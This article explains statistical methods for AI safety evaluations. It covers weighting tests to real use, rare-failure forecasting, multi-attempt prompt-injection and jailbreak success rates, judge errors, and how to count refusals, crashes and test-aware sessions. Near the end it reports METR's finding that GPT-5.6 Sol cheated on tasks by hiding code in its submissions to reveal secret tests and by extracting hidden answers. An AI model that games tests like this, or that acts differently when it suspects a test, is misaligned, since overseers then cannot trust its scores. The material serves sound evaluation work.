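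Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, gives the GPQA-Diamond results. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could therefore have good evidence that one model beats another on these questions but not that it is better at questions of this kind. Many evaluators base their intervals on the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items, which gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

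The publication also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, treating the difficulties as random draws from a population. This technique gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. For example, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table task, the models were more consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but their scores varied more between questions. Safety testers need the same breakdown to distinguish a model that always complies with a few harmful requests from one that occasionally complies with any harmful request.

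NIST also found that the difficulty labels assigned by GPQA's question writers were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. An evaluator who sorts sessions into kinds by human judgement should therefore check that failure rates differ between the kinds.

Generalized accuracy extends a claim only to items similar to those tested. To estimate it, the evaluator has to treat the test items as a random sample from a larger population. If the items are a red team's favourite attacks, that population is hard to define, but it is certainly not the sessions that customers run.

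### Sampling from real traffic

The most direct way to match the deployment distribution is to sample from it. Williams and colleagues, for example, drew a uniform sample of recent ChatGPT traffic for their simulation. Each kind of request then appears about as often as in real use, so evaluators don't have to define the kinds or estimate their weights. Models are also much less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests.

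The results include a real counterpart to the coding-agent example, in the category that OpenAI calls violent wrongdoing:

| Where OpenAI measured unsafe replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Simulated deployment, per 100,000 replies | 26.1 | 14.3 |
| Real use after release, per 100,000 replies | 35.2 | 19.7 |

Anyone who relied on the challenging prompts would have concluded that the newer model was more than twice as bad, but its rate in real use was 44% lower. This may be because GPT-5.1 handled common requests better and unusually difficult ones worse, although chance may also have contributed. The challenging prompts would still be a reasonable choice for a stress test.

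The simulation and the challenging prompts both wrongly predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1. The real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Across all 27 comparisons of this type, including those where the real rate barely changed, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

Samples of real traffic also leave some of it out. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, coding sessions, conversations with attached files and everything sent through OpenAI's developer interface. Their estimates therefore cover only part of ChatGPT use. The coding-agent company would have a similar problem if its most cautious customers, who may also run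 its riskiest jobs, did not let it store their sessions.

Outsiders rarely have access to this traffic. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use such a collection to learn roughly which failures are common, but would often get a close comparison wrong.

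After release the company will have records of both versions in use. If customers can choose their version, comparing the failure rates directly has the same flaw as comparing the months before and after release, because developers with difficult projects might switch to the new version first. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that an evaluator can avoid this bias by combining a replay of each model on stored inputs with a small experiment that assigns models to users at random and records how the outputs turn out. The ordinary logs then only make the estimates more precise. The proof requires the experiment to draw on the same population as the claim, and it covers single replies, not long exchanges in which the user reacts to the model. It doesn't cover a coding agent that works with a customer for an hour, so the company would do better to assign whole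 sessions to versions at random and compare the outcomes.

### Reweighting, and what it cannot reach

A uniform sample of 10,000 sessions would contain only about ten hostile ones, too few to estimate how often attacks succeed. The company can instead test 4,000 ordinary, 3,000 ambiguous and 3,000 hostile sessions, measure the failure rate for each kind, and add up those rates weighted by each kind's share of deployment. This method, called stratified sampling, gives the company both a usable estimate for hostile sessions and an overall rate that reflects deployment.

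Reweighting corrects the proportions of the different kinds of input, but not the inputs within each kind. If the company's testers write cruder attacks than real attackers do, the measured failure rate for hostile sessions will be too low, and no weight can correct it. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of input missing from the test, because their failure rates were not measured.

Missing inputs are common. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten widely used benchmarks for tasks such as recommending products and completing databases. In seven of them, the builders' rules had excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the population that the benchmark came from. Li also shows how to judge whether the excluded part could change a ranking. In the simplest case, where the builders drop whole test items,

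Δ_target = (1 − W)Δ_kept + WΔ_excluded

where each Δ is one model's lead over another, and W now stands for the excluded share. The ranking flips if the lead shrinks by more than Δ_kept / W between the kept items and the excluded ones. Suppose the coding-agent company cannot store 30% of its sessions, and the new version's failure rate is 0.05 percentage points lower on the rest. The flip then requires the lead to shrink by more than 0.05 / 0.3 = 0.17 points, so the new version would have to be at least 0.12 points worse on the sessions the company cannot see. The company has no data on those sessions, but its engineers can at least discuss whether a difference of that size is plausible.

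Li could check one benchmark directly because the dictionary database it was drawn from still contained the excluded entries. Restoring them reversed the order of one of 15 pairs of models, and only under one of two scoring methods. These were specialised database models, so the result is weak evidence of how often safety rankings would change, but it shows that a benchmark can leave out most of its population without changing most comparisons.

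Evaluators create another bias when they choose test items according to how particular models did on them. Some benchmark builders run a panel of models on candidate questions and keep those that few of the models solve. One model's answer can decide whether a borderline question is kept, and it is kept only if that model fails. Li proves that counting a model's own answers in this selection can put that model at a disadvantage but never at an advantage. A safety team puts the old version of a model at the same disadvantage when it builds a test set from that version's incidents. The new version will probably look safer on that set even if it is just as dangerous, because the team selected sessions in which the old version failed. The same bias may help explain why the gap between Anthropic's two models depended so much on which model's destructive sessions Anthropic used.

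### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are so harmful that a developer cares about even a handful of cases among billions of requests, but sampling traffic does not find them. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of never appearing in a simulation of a million. For this reason, their preregistered prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misbehaviour in ChatGPT covered only types that occur in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies. The test assumed that their audit would catch any type with ten or more cases in the sample.

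Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They start from the fact that a request the model refuses on one try may still work on one try in a thousand. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p. If users send n requests and the model answers each once, the probability of at least one harmful answer is

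1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 requests that each have a one in 100,000 chance of success, this comes to 63%, although no single request looks dangerous.

To forecast the most dangerous request in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues estimate p for every request in a small test and keep the ten highest values. They convert each value to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests the points should lie close to a straight line. They fit the line and extend it to the share 1/n, which gives the highest score they would expect among n requests.

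They tried this on AI-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous request would succeed on more than half of its tries.

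A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is tolerable when a developer wants to know whether a failure is likely to happen at all, but useless for choosing between rates of 0.22% and 0.25%. The forecasts also account for a larger number of requests in real use, but assume that those requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model, and that users may find new uses for it.

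Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost of estimating a small p for a single request. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from that version, and multiply each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

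If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each such answer from the unsafe version counts as one thousandth of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It estimates how often the original fails on a given request, but an evaluator who wants the failure rate in deployment must also find out how often users send such requests.

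### When the mix is unknown or will change

Developers often have to publish before they know how people will use a model, and that use later changes. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to OpenAI's standing instructions may explain some of this. They suspect the most recent traffic gives the best forecasts. They also warn against relying on past traffic when a model gains a new ability, since users will then send requests that the old records do not contain.

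An evaluator in this position should report the failure rate for each kind of input as well as the total, so that readers can apply their own weights. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing weighted scores for a few standard environments. For the coding agent, these might be a private project with one developer, a company's shared code, and a public project where strangers can submit files. Hostile sessions would be much more common in the public project, and the new version might well be the safer choice there.

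Sun and colleagues argue for giving every level of difficulty the same weight when nothing is known about the mix. They prove that this choice gives the best worst-case guarantee when nobody knows at which difficulty two models differ. But a company with customers usually knows something about the mix, so the argument rarely applies to it. The coding-agent company may not know whether attacks make up 0.05% or 0.5% of sessions, but it knows that they do not make up a third.

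With a rough range like that, the company can calculate where its conclusion would change. If ambiguous sessions stay at 4.9% and hostile ones replace ordinary ones, the two versions tie when hostile sessions reach 0.23% of use. If hostile sessions stay at 0.1%, the tie comes when ambiguous sessions reach 7.3%. Both thresholds are close enough to the current shares that a modest change in customers could reverse the ranking. The company could write:

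> We estimate that the new version would take an unapproved destructive action in 0.25% of sessions, and the old version in 0.22%. The weights come from sessions with write access between June and August 2026, excluding those of customers who do not let us store their data. The new version is worse in ordinary sessions and better in ambiguous and hostile ones. It would be safer overall if hostile sessions rose from 0.1% to more than 0.23% of use. We will recalculate the weights from the first month of traffic after release, and whenever we give the agent a new tool.

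## Fixing the measure of success, the number of attempts and the judge

In the company's figures of 0.25% and 0.22%, every session counts as one chance to fail. That suits a customer running an ordinary job, but an attacker whose first planted instruction fails can plant another. The figures are also accurate only if someone correctly decided which sessions contained a failure.

Both problems affect the attack success rate, the usual measure for testers who attack AI systems. It is the share of goals (harmful requests or tasks) for which a judge counted at least one attempt as successful, so a tester can raise it by allowing more attempts at each goal.

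### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023. In it, Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own method (method 1) and 31% for an established rival (method 2), and concluded that method 1 was more effective.

For each goal, method 1 collected 392 responses from the model. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge assessed only that one. Method 2 collected one response per goal. Method 1's 89% is therefore roughly the share of goals for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while method 2's 31% is the share for which a single response succeeds. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Method 1 may still be better, but these two numbers are not enough to tell.

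Chouldechova and colleagues then asked how much an attacker gains from repetition alone. An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods had given each method about 50 tries per goal but sent the unaltered requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison, the unaltered requests had succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. The 83% comes from a different judge and a very high randomness setting, so it does not show that repetition matches the best method. Still, repetition succeeded often enough that a method needs to beat it before it is credited with the result.

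Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary randomness setting. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. None succeeded with one try each, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries, according to a language model judge. An informal check by hand gave about 42%.

### The k-attempt rate

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a goal succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

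1 − (1 − p)^k

A system's k-attempt rate is the average of this quantity over all goals, and its one-attempt rate is the average of p. Two systems can rank in opposite orders on these rates. Suppose system A fails with probability 0.05 on every goal, while system B fails with probability 0.8 on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest.

| Attempts per goal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
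| 2 | 9.75% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |

A looks safer than B on one attempt, but B looks safer by the second attempt and far safer by the fiftieth. A developer who can block an attacker after one failed attempt might reasonably prefer A. If attackers can retry freely, B is the better choice. B's developer also has a short list of goals to work on.

A common mistake is to put the average success rate into the formula. For B, the average of 8% gives 98% for fifty attempts, when the true figure is 10%. This method overstates the k-attempt rate whenever goals differ in difficulty, because the extra attempts are wasted on goals that have already been achieved or never will be. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, and its comparison of newer models in July 2026, show how large the error can be. All of these tests involve prompt injection, in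 which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula applied to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, coding | 17.7% | 70.0% within 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed agent tasks | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

In the coding tests, the attacker could learn from its failures, which should have made later attempts more successful than the formula assumes. The measured rates were still far lower than the formula predicts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

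*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* offers a formula for this situation. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that p varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, a and b, and an average of a / (a + b). The share of goals still unmet after k attempts is then

[b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1) / (a + b + k − 1)]

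With a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, the average is 5%, the same as for system A, but fifty attempts meet about 60% of the goals, compared with 92% for system A. A tester could estimate a and b from a few attempts per goal and forecast the result of many more attempts. But the forecast depends on the shape of the curve, which implies that every goal is met eventually, so it would be badly wrong for system B.

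### Choosing k before the test

The right k depends on what an attacker could do in practice. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues for allowing several attempts. CAISI tried five kinds of prompt injection on an agent running a 2024 model, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25. CAISI considers the second figure potentially more realistic where attackers can retry at little cost. Anthropic, however, describes its 200-attempt tests as deliberately permissive, since real attackers do not know the exact system they face and each further attempt makes detection more likely.

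Both arguments apply to the coding agent. Someone who hides an instruction in a popular public project gets a new attempt every time a customer's agent reads the file, and could get thousands before anyone notices, but someone who types harmful requests into their own account may be blocked after five. The company should set k separately for these two attackers.

Results also depend on the kind of attempt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-copies of one attack, fresh variations and attacks adapted to earlier failures give different results for the same number of attempts. CAISI raised the success rate of its strongest attack from 11% to 81% by developing new attacks for the model under test. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two methods by changing both the number and the arrangement of attempts. The first method had scored 32% with one response per goal, and the second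 had scored 64% with up to 25. When each was limited to five responses, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The second method was also cut from five separate lines of search to one, so the number of attempts alone does not explain the reversal.

Even after fixing k, a tester can report either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals met at least once. In July 2026, Anthropic published both measures for an attacker with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. When Anthropic added a safeguard that scans incoming material for planted instructions, the share of successful attempts against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The percentages correspond to roughly 36 and 33 successes in 8,000 attempts, so both changes may be due to chance. Still, a developer who had not named a primary outcome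 could cite the first measure to say the safeguard helped slightly, or the second to say it did slight harm.

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing the values of k, the number of attempts, before the evaluation and reporting the results for all of them, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards. Of the four developers whose spring 2026 documents VentureBeat compared, only Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for more than one number of attempts.

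Comparing models also requires the same test and the same k. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic later retired the benchmark because its newer models were close to the best possible score, and replaced it with one that stops at 15 attempts, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0%. Comparing 63% with 2.0% would repeat the mistake of comparing 89% with 31%. Anthropic also ran the previous model, Opus 4.8, on the new benchmark, and its score of 5.5% within 15 attempts can be compared with Opus 5's 2.0% to support a claim of progress.

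A tester who saves the result of every attempt can calculate the rate for any smaller k later. If c of n independent attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them contains a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One success in 50 attempts gives 20% for k = 10. This works only if the tester carries on after the first success, and not for an attacker that learns as it goes. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the published records were not detailed enough to recalculate.

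### What counts as a success

A high attack success rate may also mean that the requests were not harmful. The comparison of 17 methods used 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material, so answering "yes, tell me more" might count as a successful attack. Yet the comparison had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that attackers could get round OpenAI's ban.

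Ten requests from one category are weak evidence about test sets in general. But a tester can do the check quickly, before running anything, by writing next to each request the rule that a full answer would break.

The next choice is how much help makes an answer a success. Nguyen and colleagues' language-model judge followed published scoring instructions. It gave a refusal zero, and rated any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it was. The score was

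(s + c − 2) / 8

and anything above 0.5 counted as a success. An answer rated 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while one rated 3 and 4 passes. Neither rating covers whether the instructions would work. A tester worried about offensive text may not need to know that, but one worried about weapons does.

### All-or-nothing scoring and "emergent" abilities

The best-known dispute over scoring rules was about capabilities. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. If dangerous abilities appeared this suddenly, tests on smaller models would give no warning. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring.

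Suppose an answer consists of L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer scores. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p^L. For ten tokens, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the score from 0.1% to 11%, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts it to 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The k-attempt formula distorts scores in the opposite direction, because it requires only one success. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted results with continuous scores, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

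All-or-nothing scoring can create a jump in performance, but later work suggests that it does not explain every jump researchers have seen. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two continuous scores on exam questions, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to climb only after the model's general prediction error had fallen below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, varying the random seed, and the models still fell into separate clusters under a continuous score.

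Counting only perfect answers as successes is sometimes the right rule. If a dangerous procedure fails unless all ten steps are correct, the share of perfect answers is closer to the real risk, while the score per step gives earlier warning. An evaluator can name the share of perfect answers as the primary outcome and also report the score per step.

### How a judge's errors change the result

Once the rule is fixed, somebody has to apply it to thousands of responses, and that is usually another AI model. Two numbers describe its errors. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. If α is the true one-attempt rate, then

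expected reported rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The first term counts the harmful responses that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, both with a true rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but on average it reports a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if its TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. An overall accuracy of 80% on both systems is therefore not enough to make the comparison fair.

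False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If 1% of responses are real failures, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would flag 5.9% of all responses, and more than four fifths of those flagged would be harmless.

In published results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. Without correct labels, nobody can say which ranking is right, but a developer free to choose the judge after the evaluation could have reported either model as safer.

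A judge's error rate differs between systems partly because models refuse in different styles. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, compared an AI judge with human reviewers on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of the 186 that the reviewers considered unsafe, but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate. Such a judge would give a model that explains its refusals a worse score than one that refuses without explanation. Error rates also vary with the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found AI judges better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe financial advice.

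The worst figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four AI judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to harmful requests. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were often barely better than guessing. One judge correctly classified 45% of one model's responses to plain requests and 58% of another's. However, people labelled only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged, so these figures cover hard cases and exclude the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The hard cases still matter because they decide how attack methods rank. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. Taking a vote among judges did not solve the problem, since on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

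More attempts also mean more chances for a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, would credit an attacker with 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts even if none had succeeded. In their own test with 100 tries per request, the measured success rate was 100% under a keyword rule that looked only for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language-model judge. Some of the responses that passed the keyword rule were incoherent. They also tested eight attack methods on three models. The method that ranked first under both the keyword rule (96%) and the classifier (62.7%) ranked last under the language-model judge (2.7%). When they read 50 of the responses this method produced from one model, they found that 31 only restated the request. They used small models, ran the experiment once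 and did not validate the language-model judge, so its figures can't be used as the correct answers for checking the other two.

If a tester knows the two error rates, the formula can be turned round:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two equally safe systems, this gives (46 − 16) / 60 and (60 − 30) / 60, both 50%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the error rates from a small set of responses with correct labels and uses those rates to adjust the pass mark. If the true rate must stay below 4%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the reported rate must stay below 8.4%. The confidence interval must then allow for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the main result. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators instead treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough fixes that do not model its errors.

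### What to write down

For its hostile sessions, the coding-agent company should record four things before it runs the test:

- The values of k for each type of attacker, with one of them named as the primary outcome. The entry should also say whether the attacker can adapt, and whether testing continues after a success. The company should give unaltered requests the same number of tries.
- The scoring rule, including any threshold, how attempts add up to a result for a goal, and which rule of the company's own each goal would break.
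- The judge's exact version, instructions and settings. If the company has to replace the judge later, it should save the old responses and have the new judge score those too.
- The judge's TPR and FPR for the old version of the agent and for the new one, measured on each version's own sessions, with the number of sessions that people labelled.

The last item requires a lot of human checking when failures are rare. If people check 200 sessions that the judge passed and find no failures, the true share of missed failures could still be as high as about 1.5%, six times the 0.25% that the company wants to report. The company can avoid most of this checking by using a program to compare each customer's files, databases and running jobs before and after the session. The program can do that almost without error, so the judge only has to decide whether the customer had approved the few destructive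 changes.

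## Refusals, failed runs, cheating and suspicion of a test

Comparing files before and after a session can show what the agent destroyed, but some sessions do not go as planned. The agent may refuse the job, crash halfway, find a way to fool the scoring program, or write in its reasoning that the task looks like a test. The company has to decide how each of these sessions counts towards the failure rate.

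Suppose it runs 1,000 test sessions, with these invented results:

- 50 contain a violation, meaning a destructive action that nobody approved.
- In 150, the agent refuses the job.
- In 100, the agent commits no violation but says that it may be under test.
- The other 700 are ordinary and safe.

The violation rate is 50/1,000, or 5.0%, over all sessions. If the company leaves out the refusals, it is 50/850, or 5.9%. If the company also leaves out the suspicious sessions, it is 50/750, or 6.7%, which is a third higher than the rate over all sessions.

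Leaving out suspicious sessions can also lower the rate. In this example, none of the 50 sessions with a violation contained any expression of suspicion. If 20 of them had, leaving out every suspicious session would have given 30/730, or 4.1%. A tester who left out only the suspicious sessions without a violation would still have reported 6.7%, because that rule can only raise the rate.

Refusals, failed runs, cheating and suspicion of a test correspond to the intercurrent events of a clinical trial, such as a patient stopping a drug or adding another. ICH describes five strategies for building these events into the research question, and investigators can use a different one for each kind of event. It does not regard the events as defects to avoid, because they also happen in ordinary medical practice.

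### The five strategies

The **treatment policy** strategy uses the outcome regardless of what happened along the way. The FDA reviewer of the dapagliflozin trial did this by keeping blood-sugar readings taken after patients started rescue medication. The coding-agent company does it when it counts a refused session as one without a violation. Refusing is part of how the product behaves, so 5.0% is the relevant rate for customers who send this mix of jobs. The strategy requires an outcome to count, so it cannot handle a patient who dies before the final reading or a session whose records are lost when the machine fails.

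A **hypothetical** strategy estimates the outcome that would have occurred without the event, as the drug company's own analysis of that trial tried to do. ICH requires investigators to describe the imagined scenario, because "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that none was available or that the patient did not need any. "If the agent had not refused" is just as vague. It could mean that the customer rephrased the request until the agent agreed, or that someone retrained the agent never to refuse, and the violation rates could be very different. Some scenarios are also of little use for a decision. For example, ICH doubts the value of asking how patients would have done if those who stopped because of side effects had continued treatment.

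A **composite** strategy makes the event part of the outcome. A patient who stops because the drug is toxic counts as a treatment failure. In a trial that scores physical functioning, investigators can give patients who die a value that reflects their inability to function. If the coding-agent company cares about usefulness as well as safety, it can count a session as bad if the agent either commits a violation or refuses a legitimate job. If all 150 refusals were of legitimate jobs, 20% of the sessions were bad.

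The **while on treatment** strategy uses only what happened before the event. For example, investigators may judge a drug for the symptoms of a terminal illness by how patients felt until they died. The company chose this strategy earlier, when it decided to count a session that ends early as it stood when it ended. This can mislead if one version usually crashes after ten minutes and the other runs for an hour, because the first has less time to do damage. ICH therefore advises investigators to report how long patients went before the event, and the company should likewise report how long sessions lasted under each version.

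A **principal stratum** strategy narrows the population to those in whom the event would happen, or to those in whom it would not. Investigators may want to know a drug's effect among patients who can tolerate it. They cannot simply compare the patients who tolerated it with the control group, because they do not know which control patients would have tolerated it. For the coding agent, the equivalent population is the requests that neither version would refuse, which the company can look for by giving every request to both versions.

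### Why dropping runs can reverse a comparison

The 5.9% is a correct answer to one question: how often does the agent commit a violation in the sessions it agrees to take on? The trouble starts when the company uses such rates to compare two versions. If v is the violation rate over all sessions and q is the share that a version refuses, then leaving out the refusals gives

v / (1 − q)

This raises a version's rate more when the version refuses more often, even if the refusals prevented harm. In another invented test, both versions receive the same 1,000 requests. The old version refuses none and the new one refuses 400.

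| Sessions that count | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Whatever each version did not refuse | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 40 of 600 (6.7%) |
| The 600 requests that neither version refused | 45 of 600 (7.5%) | 40 of 600 (6.7%) |

The new version does less damage on the full set, but it looks worse once the company drops the refusals, because the 400 requests it refused were mostly easy ones. The old version failed on only five of them. With the refusals dropped, the new version is scored on the hard requests, while the old version is still scored on the easy ones too. On the 600 requests that both versions accepted, the new version does better again.

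ICH gives the same warning about patients. Those who have an event on the new drug often differ from those who have it on the control, so comparing the two subsets mixes the drug's effect with differences between the patients. Investigators lose the protection of randomisation, just as the company loses the benefit of giving both versions the same requests.

Real refusals are less consistent than those in the table. A model may refuse a request on three tries in ten, which makes it unclear whether the request belongs in the group. The company could keep only requests that both versions accepted on, say, five trial runs each, and then measure violations on fresh runs. It would still have to decide how to count a fresh run in which a version refuses. Counting it as a run without a violation avoids a second round of exclusions.

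### Crashes and timeouts

If a power cut in the data centre interrupts a session, the company can treat the session as missing data and run it again, because the agent didn't cause the power cut and the other version was just as likely to be interrupted. The research organisation METR tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR starts six independent runs of each task and often has to restart some because its infrastructure breaks or the task itself needs fixing.

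An agent that fills the disk, or repeats one command until its time is up, has caused its own failure. If the company reruns such sessions until they finish, it will be evaluating a product that never crashes, unlike the one its customers will get. The error message may not show the cause, since either the agent or the tester can make a machine run out of memory. ICH advises investigators to record why data are missing, because "loss to follow-up" sometimes means that the patient stopped taking a drug that was not working. The reasons should also be recorded when people drop out of a laboratory trial. The company should log what ended each session, and the person who assigns the cause should not know whether the session contained a violation.

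How a timeout counts depends on whose limit the agent reached. If customers' sessions also stop after an hour, the limit is part of the product and the session can count as it stood. If the limit exists only to save the tester money, a session that was safe for an hour might have turned destructive later. The company needs to know whether it would have, and can find out by running the session again with a higher limit. METR checks for this problem after its runs by looking at whether the token budget was large enough.

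### Cheating on the score

Models can also game the scoring. NIST considers this especially acute for agents, because being able to write and run code gives them many unintended ways to solve a task. Gaming can change a published number greatly, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, which METR usually estimates by paying people to do the task. METR then finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret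 tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Language models and keyword searches flag suspect runs, METR's staff flag others by hand, and several people review them before anyone changes a score. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. METR (2026) published the horizon under three rules:

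| How cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Counting cheating as failure is a composite strategy. It measures how long a task Sol can complete within the rules, but Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success is a treatment policy strategy, since the score counts however Sol obtained it. That would suit a customer who cares only whether the tests pass, but it gives Sol credit for work it did not do.

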